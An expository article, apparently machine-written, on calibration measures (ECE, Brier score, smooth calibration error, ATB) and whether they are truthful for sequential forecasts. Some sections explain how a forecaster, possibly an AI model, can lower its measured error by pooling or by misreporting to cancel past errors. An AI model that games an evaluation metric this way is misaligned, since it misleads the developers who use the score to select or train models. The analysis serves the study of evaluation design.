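# Truthful calibration measures for sequential predictions by AI agents

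## Calibration, expected calibration error and what makes a measure truthful

A calibration measure compares a record of stated probabilities with the observed outcomes and gives a non-negative error, which is smaller the better the two match. Meteorologists, medical researchers and developers of machine-learning systems use such measures to judge forecasters, which can be people, statistical models or AI agents that report how confident they are in their own work. A measure is truthful if a forecaster minimizes its expected error by reporting the probabilities it believes. The most widely used measure, expected calibration error (ECE), is not truthful.

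"Truthful" in this sense is a recent term. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) began the systematic study of truthfulness for forecasts made in sequence. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) then gave an exactly truthful measure for forecasts made all at once. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) proved that no measure for sequential forecasts can be exactly truthful and also distinguish calibrated forecasts from miscalibrated ones.

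### Calibration

A forecaster that gives a probability of rain for the next day is calibrated if rain fell on 30 percent of the days for which it said 30 percent, and likewise for every other value it used. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid proved that a forecaster whose probabilities all follow from one consistent probability distribution must expect to be calibrated in the long run. The theorem applies not only to days grouped by stated probability but to any infinite series of days, provided each day is selected using only information available the evening before. The forecaster must believe, with probability one, that the difference between its average forecast for those days and the frequency of rain on them will shrink to zero. Dawid found this awkward for the theory, since real forecasters are often miscalibrated and a sensible one would allow for that possibility.

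Calibration is a weak requirement. As Dawid pointed out, a forecaster who predicts the long-term frequency of rain every day meets it without distinguishing rainy days from dry ones. Dawid treated calibration as a minimal property that good forecasts should have.

Dawid's forecaster makes each forecast after seeing the outcomes of the earlier ones. This is the sequential setting, which has T rounds with one report and then one outcome in each. In the batch setting, the forecaster fixes all T reports before seeing any outcome, as when researchers run a trained classifier over a set of test images. The distinction matters for incentives because a sequential forecaster can look at its record so far and adjust later reports to improve it.

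### Expected calibration error

To compute ECE, group the rounds by the probability reported. Let $n_p$ be the number of rounds with report $p$, and let $\hat p$ be the fraction of those rounds in which the event happened. Then

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{p} \frac{n_p}{T}\,\lvert \hat p - p \rvert .$$

Expected calibration error is the average gap between forecast and observed frequency, weighted by how often the forecaster used each value. Dividing by T, the number of rounds, makes it an error per round. Haghtalab and colleagues work with totals over all T rounds, so this section divides their rates by T. For example, a total that grows like √T becomes an error that shrinks like 1/√T.

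Take an invented record of ten forecasts in which the forecaster used four values.

| Reported probability | Times reported | Events | Observed frequency | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.08 |

The contributions add up to an ECE of 0.29. With two or three forecasts per value, much of that could be luck.

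If every report changes by about a thousandth, so that no two are equal, each forecast becomes its own group with an observed frequency of 0 or 1. The ECE then jumps to about 0.39, although nobody would act differently on the altered forecasts. Gokul and colleagues treat continuity as a desirable property that ECE lacks. Smooth calibration error, which multiplies each forecast's error by a slowly varying function of the report before averaging, has no such jumps.

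### Bins, and why their number changes the answer

A neural network that outputs probabilities to many decimal places hardly ever repeats one, so its forecasts are in the position of the altered record. The usual remedy is to pool nearby reports. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, applied it to classifiers. The report is the network's confidence in its top answer, and the event is that the answer is correct. They divided the interval from 0 to 1 into M bins of equal width and computed

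$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{binned}} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\lvert B_m\rvert}{n}\,\bigl\lvert \mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m) \bigr\rvert ,$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin m, acc is the fraction of them that were correct, conf is their average confidence and n is the total number of predictions. On a standard set of small images, they found that a 110-layer network had an average confidence well above its accuracy, while an older five-layer design was close to calibrated.

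Binning can hide miscalibration because reports that are too high cancel reports that are too low within a wide bin, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) also points out. The ten forecasts above had an ECE of 0.29. Splitting them into two bins at 0.5 gives a binned ECE of 0.05, since the five low reports average 0.28 against a frequency of 0.20 and the five high ones average 0.78 against 0.80. A single bin gives 0.03. Given unlimited data, binning can hide miscalibration but cannot add to it, so a fixed set of bins yields a lower bound on the true calibration error, as *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) explains.

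With limited data, narrow bins instead overstate calibration error. If a calibrated forecaster's reports all lie close to one half, chance alone produces an average gap between report and frequency of about 0.04 in a bin of 100 forecasts and about 0.19 in a bin of four. Splitting the same data into more bins therefore raises the measured error even though the forecaster is calibrated. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions*, proved a general form of this for a version of binned ECE that weights bins by width instead of by count. If the bins narrow as data accumulate while the number of forecasts per bin stays bounded over some range, a perfectly calibrated forecaster's expected error never falls below a positive constant. They add that the choice of bins is arbitrary enough for an analyst to fudge the result, on purpose or by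 accident.

Nobody has found a bin count that suits every data set. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no estimator of the squared version of ECE can be consistent on finite samples without assumptions about the forecaster or the data. As a practical compromise, Hartline and colleagues suggest letting the number of bins grow as the cube root of the number of forecasts, which gives ten bins for a thousand forecasts. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) instead keeps adding bins as long as accuracy still rises from each bin to the next.

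Language models that state their confidence in words or digits pose a different problem for ECE, because they may use only a few values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer test questions and attach an integer confidence from 0 to 100, then computed ECE with ten bins. ECE ranged from 0.08 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to 0.17 for Alibaba's Qwen3-30B. Each model's three most common values accounted for 78.2 to 92.1 percent of its answers, which left most bins sparse or empty. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 on 68.4 percent of the questions and was right on 79 percent of those. Multiplying 68.4 percent by the 21-point gap gives 0.14, nearly all of the model's ECE of 0.15. When answers cluster like this, moving a single bin edge can change the ECE. For example, ten equal bins put answers of 95 and 100 together, while twenty separate them.

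### Completeness, soundness and truthfulness

Such erratic behavior is a reason to set minimum standards for calibration measures. Let $r_1,\dots,r_T$ be the reports, $y_1,\dots,y_T$ the outcomes (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), and $\mathrm{Cal}_T(r,y)$ the error that a measure assigns to the whole record.

A measure is complete if calibrated forecasts earn an expected error that tends to zero as the record grows. Hartline and colleagues, and Gokul and colleagues after them, make this precise by drawing T independent pairs of a report R and an outcome Y from a distribution D. If D is calibrated, meaning that $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid R] = R$, completeness requires

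$$\lim_{T\to\infty} \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Cal}_T(r,y)\bigr] = 0 .$$

A measure is sound if miscalibrated forecasts earn an error that stays away from zero. For every D that is not calibrated,

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty} \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Cal}_T(r,y)\bigr] > 0 .$$

Unbinned ECE is not complete by this standard. Hartline and colleagues take reports spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, each of them the true probability of its event. No two reports coincide, so each group contains one forecast and the ECE is at least 1/3 however long the record grows. Haghtalab and colleagues nevertheless list ECE as complete, because their definition is weaker. It requires zero error for forecasts that name every outcome in advance, and otherwise covers only a forecaster who reports the correct constant for a coin of fixed bias, a case in which ECE does vanish. The looser standard is also weaker on soundness.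 Hartline and colleagues construct a measure that meets it but checks little beyond the overall average of the reports.

Truthfulness concerns the forecaster's options. In the sequential setting the truthful forecaster reports the true probability of each outcome given everything seen so far:

$$p_t^* = \Pr\bigl[y_t = 1 \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}\bigr].$$

A strategy S is any rule that picks each report from the outcomes already seen. It may use full knowledge of the distribution that generates the outcomes, but it cannot look ahead. A measure is exactly truthful if no strategy has a lower expected error than the truthful forecaster, whatever the distribution:

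$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Cal}_T(p^*,y)\bigr] \le \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Cal}_T(S(y),y)\bigr] \quad \text{for every } S .$$

The batch version is the same inequality with independent outcomes and with reports that the forecaster has fixed in advance.

Approximate truthfulness allows some gain from misreporting and puts a limit on it. A measure is additively truthful with slack β if the truthful forecaster's expected error exceeds that of any strategy by at most β:

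$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Cal}_T(p^*,y)\bigr] \le \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Cal}_T(S(y),y)\bigr] + \beta .$$

It is multiplicatively truthful with factor α if the truthful error is at most α times that of any strategy:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Cal}_T(p^*,y)\bigr] \le \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Cal}_T(S(y),y)\bigr] .$$

Suppose truthful reports have an expected error of 0.012 and the best strategy gets 0.010. This satisfies the additive condition with a slack of 0.002, or the multiplicative condition with a factor of 1.2. The multiplicative condition is strictest near zero. If any strategy can reach an expected error of exactly zero, truthful reports must reach it too, however large α is. Haghtalab and colleagues combine the two conditions and bound the truthful error by α times the best achievable error plus β. They say a measure has a truthfulness gap when some strategy gets a far lower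 error than truthful reporting. For ECE, they found that the best strategy can have zero error while truthful reports have a constant error per round.

A measure can be truthful and still useless. For example, a measure that assigns zero to every record is exactly truthful, because no misreport can improve on zero. Requiring completeness and soundness as well rules it out, and the research problem is to find a measure with all three properties.

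Truthfulness, as defined here, is a property of a score and concerns which reports earn a forecaster the best result. Whether a language model asserts what it believes is a separate question, and a model can mislead its users even when its evaluators use a perfectly truthful measure. The definition also does not require the forecaster to have intentions. If developers choose among candidate models by measured error, a measure that is not truthful can lead them to prefer a model with distorted probabilities over one that outputs the true ones. Where the forecaster does have beliefs, Hartline and colleagues read the probabilities in the definition as those beliefs, which may be wrong. For example, a doctor judged by a truthful measure has no reason to state a tumour risk other than the one she believes. For the models that Dai and Wang tested, it is unclear how far an answer of 95 reflects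 a belief. They suspect that the most common value is partly a default output.

### Proper scoring rules and the Brier score

Statisticians solved one version of the incentive problem long ago. A proper scoring rule is a loss for a single forecast whose expected value is smallest when the forecaster reports the true probability. Squared error is the simplest case. If the event has probability p and the report is r, then

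$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(r-y)^2\bigr] = p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = (r-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The forecaster controls only $(r-p)^2$, which is zero exactly when $r = p$. Logarithmic loss, the usual training objective for classifiers, is also proper.

The Brier score is the average squared error over a record. Each round's loss depends only on that round's report and outcome, so the same algebra applies after every possible history, and a forecaster gains nothing by adjusting its reports to offset earlier errors. The Brier score is therefore exactly truthful in both the batch and sequential settings, even when outcomes depend on one another.

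The Brier score is not complete. A forecaster who reports 0.5 for every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated and could not do better, yet scores 0.25 on every toss. A miscalibrated forecaster who says 0.8 about events that happen 90 percent of the time has a lower expected score, 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Anyone who used the Brier score as a calibration error would therefore rank the miscalibrated forecaster above the calibrated one. Haghtalab and colleagues accordingly classify proper scoring rules as truthful and sound but not complete.

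Subtracting the part of the squared error due to chance, p(1 − p), would fix this, but the evaluator does not know p. Subtracting r(1 − r) instead, where r is the forecaster's own report, removes the incentive to report truthfully. The expected score is then lowest at r = (2p + 1)/4, so a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.9 does best to report 0.7.

The Brier score can instead be split after the fact. Among the rounds with report p, the average squared error is $(p-\hat p)^2 + \hat p(1-\hat p)$, by the same algebra as before with the observed frequency in place of the true probability. Averaging over all the groups, and writing $\bar y$ for the overall frequency of the event, gives

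$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_p \frac{n_p}{T}(p-\hat p)^2}_{\text{calibration}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_p \frac{n_p}{T}(\hat p-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}} .$$

The calibration term is similar to ECE but uses squared gaps. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separated likelier events from less likely ones, and higher resolution lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes. For the ten forecasts in the table, the score is 0.096 − 0.133 + 0.250 = 0.213. The coin forecaster has almost no calibration error and no resolution, so its score is roughly the uncertainty term, about 0.25.

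The calibration term of the Brier score is not truthful on its own. A forecaster chooses which rounds share a group through its reports, and it can give up resolution to make its groups look better calibrated. The full Brier score removes this incentive because it is proper, so any expected improvement in calibration from misreporting comes with at least as large an expected loss in resolution. An evaluator who uses only the calibration term does not penalize that loss.

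There is still a serious case for reporting a proper score, and even for reporting nothing else. When two forecasters answer the same questions, the p(1 − p) terms are identical for both and cancel from the difference between their scores, so incompleteness does not affect the comparison. The Brier score also requires no bins, and it penalizes forecasts that are calibrated but uninformative. Half of the ten events in the table happened, so a forecaster who reported 0.5 every time would have an ECE of zero, against 0.29 for the forecaster in the table, but a worse Brier score, 0.250 against 0.213. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) reports ECE as the standard baseline but similarly warns that a language model with uniformly high confidence can get a deceptively low ECE when most of its answers are right.

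The case weakens when the questions differ. A Brier score of 0.20 may come from excellent forecasts of hard events or from poor forecasts of easy ones, and readers cannot tell which from the score alone. Someone deciding whether to take a stated 70 percent at face value needs to know how well calibrated the forecaster is. If the record only informs readers, it makes sense to publish a calibration error alongside the Brier score. If developers will use the number to choose which model to keep or to set a model's reward in training, the proper score is safer to optimise, because a forecaster cannot expect to improve it by misreporting.

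## How a forecaster lowers its calibration error by misreporting

A forecaster that knows the true probabilities can often lower its calibration error by misreporting them. It can pool, giving a single value for events with different probabilities, or it can correct the past, choosing later reports so that their errors cancel earlier ones. Pooling also works in the batch setting, but correcting the past requires the sequential setting.

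### Pooling

The events that showed ECE to be incomplete, with true probabilities spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, also show the gain from pooling. Truthful reports never repeat, so their ECE is simply the average distance between report and outcome. For an event of probability p, that distance is 1 − p with probability p, and p with probability 1 − p, which averages 2p(1 − p). Over the whole range this gives

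$$3\int_{1/3}^{2/3} 2p(1-p)\,dp = \tfrac{13}{27} \approx 0.48 .$$

A forecaster that says 0.5 every time has only one group, so its ECE is the distance between 0.5 and the overall frequency of the event. This distance averages about 0.004 when T = 10,000 and shrinks like 1/√T. Hartline and colleagues use this example to show that a forecaster can gain by discarding its information. The Brier score, which is proper, gives the truthful forecaster the better (lower) score, 0.241 versus 0.250 for the constant one.

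Calibration is not meant to measure accuracy, so the constant and truthful forecasters, which are both calibrated, should both have low ECE. Yet the truthful forecaster's ECE is more than a hundred times larger. A forecaster that always says 0.51 is not calibrated, but its expected ECE is only about 0.010, so ranking by ECE would place it far ahead of the truthful forecaster.

Binning removes most, but not all, of this advantage. With ten equal bins, the truthful forecaster's reports fall into four of them, and its expected binned ECE at T = 10,000 is about 0.008. The constant forecaster's is still 0.004. The truthful forecaster's error is higher because it adds up chance errors from four bins instead of one.

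### Correcting past errors

Haghtalab and colleagues illustrate the other strategy with rounds in blocks of three. The first outcome in each block is a fair coin toss, the second is always 0 and the third is always 1. The forecaster knows this. The strategic reports depend on how the coin landed.

| Round | Outcome | Truthful report | Strategic report if the coin gave 1 | Strategic report if the coin gave 0 |
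| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Fair coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | Always 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

Repeating the block 100 times gives 300 rounds. The truthful forecaster makes no error on the certain rounds. It reports 1/2 only on the 100 coin tosses, and the number of ones in those tosses typically differs from 50 by about four. Its expected ECE is therefore about 4/300, or 0.013.

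The strategic forecaster says 1/2 exactly twice in every block, once when the outcome is 1 and once when it is 0. Its reports of 0 and 1 are always right. Its ECE is therefore exactly zero however the coins land. But once per block it says 1/2 about an event whose outcome it already knows, which raises its average squared error from 0.083 to 0.167.

Merely pooling all 300 rounds under a forecast of 1/2 would give the same ECE as truthful forecasting, because the certain zeros and ones balance and any surplus from the coins remains. A forecaster in the batch setting also could not copy the strategic reports, because it would have to choose which certain round to misreport before the coin landed.

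The forecaster can also need far fewer misreports when the outcomes come in a different order. Gokul and colleagues rearrange the same outcomes into three long blocks, coin tosses first, then zeros, then ones. Suppose 56 of 100 tosses give 1. The forecaster then says 1/2 on 12 of the certain zeros, which makes 56 ones in 112 reports of 1/2, and reports truthfully after that. On average it needs about eight such misreports, compared with 100 in the interleaved version. The ECE is again exactly zero, while the average squared error rises only from 0.083 to about 0.090, so an accuracy check would barely detect the change.

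Pooling and correction together produce the largest gap. Haghtalab and colleagues return to the blocks of three but give each coin its own, slightly different probability between 1/4 and 3/4. Each truthful report on a coin then forms its own group and misses the outcome by at least 1/4. Because coins make up a third of the rounds, the truthful ECE is at least 1/12, regardless of the number of rounds. A strategic forecaster who reports 1/2 for every coin and makes the same corrections as before has an ECE of zero.

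Researchers knew that forecasters could repair their calibration records before anyone studied truthfulness systematically. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster that knows nothing about the weather can guarantee long-run calibration on any sequence of rainy and dry days, provided it picks its forecasts partly at random. In *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (2021), Foster and Hart derived this and several related results from the principle that a forecaster should choose each forecast so that its new error tends to go in the opposite direction to its past errors. If its forecasts of rain have been too high, its next ones tend to be too low. Foster and Hart suggest calling this "backcasting" rather than forecasting, because it repairs the record without predicting anything about tomorrow.

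Foster and Hart see this as a useful guarantee because a traveller landing in an unfamiliar city can take a calibrated forecast at face value when deciding whether to unpack an umbrella, without first learning the local forecaster's habits. The guarantee is useful for their forecaster, which knows nothing about the weather and so loses no information by hedging, but a forecaster that knows the true probabilities does lose information, as the strategic reports of 1/2 show. Foster and Hart also suggest that hedging may help explain why forecasting sites such as FiveThirtyEight, and the most accurate amateur forecasters in tournaments, are so well calibrated. They do not claim that anyone hedges on purpose, and they propose checking whether these forecasters' current errors offset their earlier ones.

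Qiao and Valiant, in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping* (2021), also noted that a forecaster can lower its ECE by basing its predictions on its past errors. Haghtalab and colleagues modelled the three-round block on one of Qiao and Valiant's examples. Qiao and Valiant studied how small an ECE a forecaster can guarantee when an adversary picks the outcomes, and they proved that no forecaster can guarantee an ECE of order 1/√T. Their observation about past errors motivated the sidestepping technique in the proof.

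### Other calibration measures

Much of the problem with ECE is that it treats reports of 0.49 and 0.51 as unrelated. If a forecaster makes these two reports and the outcomes are 0 and 1 respectively, its ECE is 0.49, although reporting 0.50 both times would have been perfectly calibrated. Several other measures let the errors of nearby reports offset one another.

Smooth calibration error, which Kakade and Foster introduced in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium* (2008), weights each round's error by a function of the report and takes the worst case over slowly varying functions:

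$$\mathrm{smCE}(r,y) = \sup_{f}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(r_t)\,(y_t - r_t).$$

Here f takes values between −1 and 1, and its values at two reports can differ by no more than the reports do. Without this limit on its slope, f would equal 1 wherever the event happened more often than reported and −1 wherever it happened less often, and the formula would give ECE. The limit gives nearby reports nearly the same weight. In the test case the two weights can differ by at most 0.02, so the smooth error is about 0.005.

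Distance from calibration, due to Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2023), is the average amount by which the reports would have to change to become perfectly calibrated:

$$\mathrm{dist}(r,y) = \min_{q}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lvert r_t - q_t\rvert ,$$

where q ranges over all report sequences that are perfectly calibrated for the outcomes y. The answer in the test case is 0.01. A variant called the lower distance, which Hartline and colleagues use, always lies within a factor of two of the smooth calibration error.

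Interval calibration error is the smallest total of binned ECE and average bin width over all divisions of the range from 0 to 1 into intervals. The average width is taken over reports, counting the width of the interval that each report falls into. The best division depends on the reports and outcomes, so the bins are not fixed in advance. Wider intervals let more errors cancel but increase the average width. In the test case, a single interval from 0.49 to 0.51 gives a total of 0.02.

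Laplace-kernel calibration error has the same formula as smooth calibration error but uses a different family of functions. The condition ∫f(x)² dx + ∫f′(x)² dx ≤ 1 on each function f replaces the limit on slope.

U-calibration error, from *U-Calibration* by Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), takes the view of someone who acts on the forecasts. Let S be a proper scoring rule with values between −1 and 1, standing for that person's losses. Then

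$$\mathrm{UCal}(r,y) = \sup_{S}\ \frac{1}{T}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} S(y_t,r_t) - \inf_{a\in[0,1]}\sum_{t=1}^{T} S(y_t,a)\right].$$

The bracketed expression is the extra loss from following the forecasts instead of the best constant report chosen in hindsight. Maximum swap regret uses a stronger benchmark, with a separate best replacement for each value the forecaster used. This regret lies between the square of ECE and twice ECE, so it is zero exactly when ECE is zero.

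### Truthfulness gaps under these measures

Pooling can also lower a forecaster's error on smoother measures, though by less. Hartline and colleagues proved that, whatever the outcomes, replacing every report with the average of all the reports never raises ECE, binned ECE, smooth calibration error or the lower distance from calibration, so the forecaster takes no risk by pooling.

The proof compares each measure with one number. Let $\bar r$ be the average report and $\bar y$ the overall frequency of the event. A forecaster that always says $\bar r$ has an error of $\lvert\bar y-\bar r\rvert$ under all four measures. For the original reports, the triangle inequality gives

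$$\sum_p \frac{n_p}{T}\lvert\hat p-p\rvert \;\ge\; \Bigl\lvert\sum_p \frac{n_p}{T}(\hat p-p)\Bigr\rvert = \lvert\bar y-\bar r\rvert .$$

Binned ECE obeys the same inequality, with bins in place of single values. For smooth calibration error, the inequality follows from the constant functions 1 and −1, which both qualify as slowly varying. For the lower distance, any calibrated set of replacement reports must average $\bar y$, so the original reports must change by at least $\lvert\bar y-\bar r\rvert$ on average.

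Hartline and colleagues consider two forecasts, for events with true probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75. The pooled forecaster reports 0.5 both times. The smooth calibration error values below are theirs, and ECE is computed in the same way.

| Outcomes | Probability | ECE, truthful | ECE, pooled | Smooth error, truthful | Smooth error, pooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 3/16 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
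| 1, 1 | 3/16 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1 | 9/16 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.063 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1/16 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.188 | 0 |
| Expected error | | 0.375 | 0.188 | 0.234 | 0.188 |

In the most likely case, the truthful forecaster favored the outcome that occurred in both events, yet it still has a larger error than the forecaster that pools. Pooling halves the expected ECE but reduces the smooth error by only a fifth. This difference is typical of the batch setting, where Hartline and colleagues note that smooth calibration error is truthful up to a constant factor, so no choice of fixed reports can make it an arbitrarily small fraction of the error from truthful reporting.

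U-calibration error is not on their list, and pooling can raise it. In the three-round blocks, a truthful forecaster knows two of the three outcomes and comfortably beats any constant report, so its U-calibration error is almost always zero. A forecaster that reports 1/2 in every round has a positive error whenever the coins land on heads and tails an unequal number of times.

The smoother measures are far more vulnerable to a forecaster who misreports to offset past errors. In the 300-round example, the truthful forecaster's error comes only from the coin tosses, so its smooth calibration error is 0.013, the same as its ECE. The strategic forecaster again gets exactly zero. Haghtalab and colleagues looked for such gaps in all the existing measures and found these per-round results:

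| Measure | Best strategy's expected error | Truthful forecaster's expected error | Outcomes that show the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ECE | 0 | At least a constant | Three-round blocks, every coin with a different bias |
| Maximum swap regret | 0 | At least a constant | Three-round blocks, every coin with a different bias |
| Smooth calibration error | 0 | Order 1/√T | Three-round blocks, fair coins |
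| Distance from calibration | 0 | Order 1/√T | Three-round blocks, fair coins |
| Interval calibration error | 0 | Order 1/√T | Three-round blocks, fair coins |
| Laplace-kernel calibration error | 0 | Order 1/√T | Three-round blocks, fair coins |
| U-calibration error | At most order 1/T | Order 1/√T | Fair coins for half the record, then certain ones |

A best error of exactly zero rules out multiplicative truthfulness for the first six measures.

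U-calibration error needed a different example because the truthful forecaster does so well on the three-round blocks. In the new one, the outcomes in the first half are fair coin tosses and those in the second half are all 1. The strategic forecaster reports 5/8 throughout the first half, which is too high. It keeps reporting 5/8 for roughly the first third of the second half, which is too low, until the accumulated errors cancel to within 1. After that it reports 1. Its total U-calibration error is at most 4 except in rare cases, so the error per round shrinks like 1/T.

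A crude repair is to add 1/√T to every forecaster's smooth calibration error. Nobody can then score below 1/√T, and the truthful forecaster's error before the addition is at most of order 1/√T for every distribution of outcomes, so its score is within a constant factor of the best strategy's. Haghtalab and colleagues reject this measure as incomplete because a forecaster that predicts every outcome correctly would score 1/√T instead of 0, though the measure does satisfy the later definition of completeness. Their own measure, the subsampled smooth calibration error (SSCE), achieves a constant factor by scoring random subsets of rounds.

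### A gap for almost every sequence of independent outcomes

The three-round block includes rounds whose outcomes are certain, placed where the forecaster needs them, but misreporting can also help without such rounds. *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction* (Qiao and Zheng, 2024) shows this for a fair coin tossed T times. A truthful forecaster, who always predicts 1/2, has a distance from calibration of order 1/√T. A strategic forecaster can reduce that distance to order (log T)^c/T, for some constant c.

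Haghtalab and colleagues extended this to all sequences of independent outcomes whose probabilities stay between δ and 1 − δ, for any fixed δ above zero. On every such sequence, the truthful forecaster has a smooth calibration error of order 1/√T, while some strategy achieves

$$O\!\left(\frac{(\log T)^{3/2}}{T}\right).$$

The same two rates hold for distance from calibration. The condition on the probabilities matters only for the truthful forecaster's error. If every outcome were certain, truthful reports would have an error of zero, and misreporting could not lower it.

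The strategy relies on the property that makes these measures continuous. Suppose a forecaster predicting 10,000 fair coin tosses reports 1/2 for the first 5,000, and 2,540 of them give 1, which is 40 more than expected. It then raises its report to 0.538, following the formula of Haghtalab and colleagues. Of the 0.038 increase, 0.008 is the surplus of 40 spread over 5,000 rounds, and 0.030 is a margin to make success likely. Because the coin is fair, the new reports exceed the outcomes by an average of 0.038 per round, which cancels the surplus after about 1,000 rounds.

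The record now has an error of +40 at the report 0.5 and about −40 at 0.538. ECE adds the absolute values of these errors, for a total of about 80, so misreporting would have increased the error under ECE. Under smooth calibration error, the weights on the two reports can differ by at most 0.038, so the total is only about 40 × 0.038, or 1.5. A truthful forecaster would still have a surplus of around 40.

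The forecaster then starts again on the roughly 4,000 remaining rounds, predicting 1/2 for half of them and correcting in the other half. Each stage uses at least half of the rounds left, so the number of stages grows only like log T. On average, a stage adds at most order √(log T) to the total error. Multiplying the number of stages by the error per stage and dividing by T gives the rate in the theorem.

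When the true probabilities vary, the forecaster begins each stage by comparing their average over the first half of the remaining rounds with their average over all of them. If the two are close, it proceeds much as with the coin. If they are far apart, it reports the midpoint between them. Suppose the probability is 0.4 throughout the first half and 0.6 throughout the second, so that the averages are 0.4 and 0.5. The forecaster reports 0.45 every round. Its reports are too high by 0.05 per round in the first half and too low by 0.15 per round in the second, so the errors cancel about a third of the way through the second half. A single round changes the running total of errors by at most 1, so the forecaster can end the stage when the total is within 1 of zero. Because it has reported only one value, the smooth error of the whole stage is at most 1, even though every report was false. The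 same rule gives the report of 5/8 in the U-calibration example, which is the midpoint of 1/2 and 3/4.

When a probability is near 0 or 1, the corrected report could fall outside the permitted range. The forecaster therefore shifts its first-half reports towards whichever of 0 or 1 is nearer, so that it can predict the direction of the error it will have to correct.

A real forecaster would find this strategy hard to follow, since it requires the true probabilities of future rounds as well as the current one. Correcting errors doesn't in itself require these probabilities. *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining 2√T Distance to Calibration* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) gives a procedure that needs no advance knowledge of the outcomes and keeps the distance from calibration within 2/√T, even against an adversary. For fair coins, the truthful forecaster's error is of the same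 order. A low distance from calibration is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster knows anything about the events.

The possible gain from misreporting depends on the measure and the length of the record. Truthful reports never have a smooth calibration error above order 1/√T, so misreporting cannot gain more than that, and the gain shrinks as the record grows. ECE has no such limit. For a million fair coin tosses, the truthful smooth error is about 0.0004, while the theorem's (log T)^{3/2}/T is about 0.00005. For 10,000 tosses, the figures are 0.004 and 0.003, close enough that the theorem's unknown constant could eliminate the advantage. Misreporting can still help on some short records, since the three-round blocks allow an error of exactly zero after 300 rounds. Over thousands of rounds, misreporting matters little if an evaluator is using smooth calibration error to separate a forecaster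 with an error of 0.30 from one with 0.05. It matters more when the forecasters' errors are all close to 1/√T, because a lower score may then come from correcting past errors rather than from better probabilities.

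## Exactly truthful measures for forecasts made all at once

A forecaster in the batch setting cannot react to outcomes, but it can still pool. Hartline and colleagues designed a calibration measure, the averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB), that removes the incentive to do so. If the outcomes are independent, no set of fixed reports has a lower expected ATB than the true probabilities. ATB is also complete and sound.

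### Computing ATB

Draw a cut point q at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Put the reports below q in one bin and the rest in another. In each bin, add up the reports and subtract the number of events, which gives the bin's total bias. Square the two biases, add them and divide by T². ATB is the average of this result over all cut points:

$$\mathrm{ATB}(r,y) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\frac{1}{T^2}\left(\Bigl(\sum_{t:\,r_t<q}(r_t-y_t)\Bigr)^2+\Bigl(\sum_{t:\,r_t\ge q}(r_t-y_t)\Bigr)^2\right)\right].$$

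In practice q doesn't have to be drawn at random, because the bins change only when q passes one of the reports. The invented record of ten forecasts, whose ECE was 0.29, used the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, which divide the possible cut points into five ranges.

| Cut point | Bias below the cut | Bias above the cut | Sum of squares | Share of cut points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.2 |
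| 0.2 to 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.17 | 0.3 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

The weighted average of the sums is 0.386, and dividing by 10² gives an ATB of 0.0039.

### Why truthful reports minimize the expected error

The proof uses the fact that the variance of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances. Fix the reports and the cut point, and let B be one of the two bins. The expected square of any quantity is the square of its mean plus its variance, so

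$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_{t\in B}(r_t-y_t)\Bigr)^2\Bigr] = \Bigl(\sum_{t\in B}(r_t-p_t)\Bigr)^2+\sum_{t\in B}p_t(1-p_t),$$

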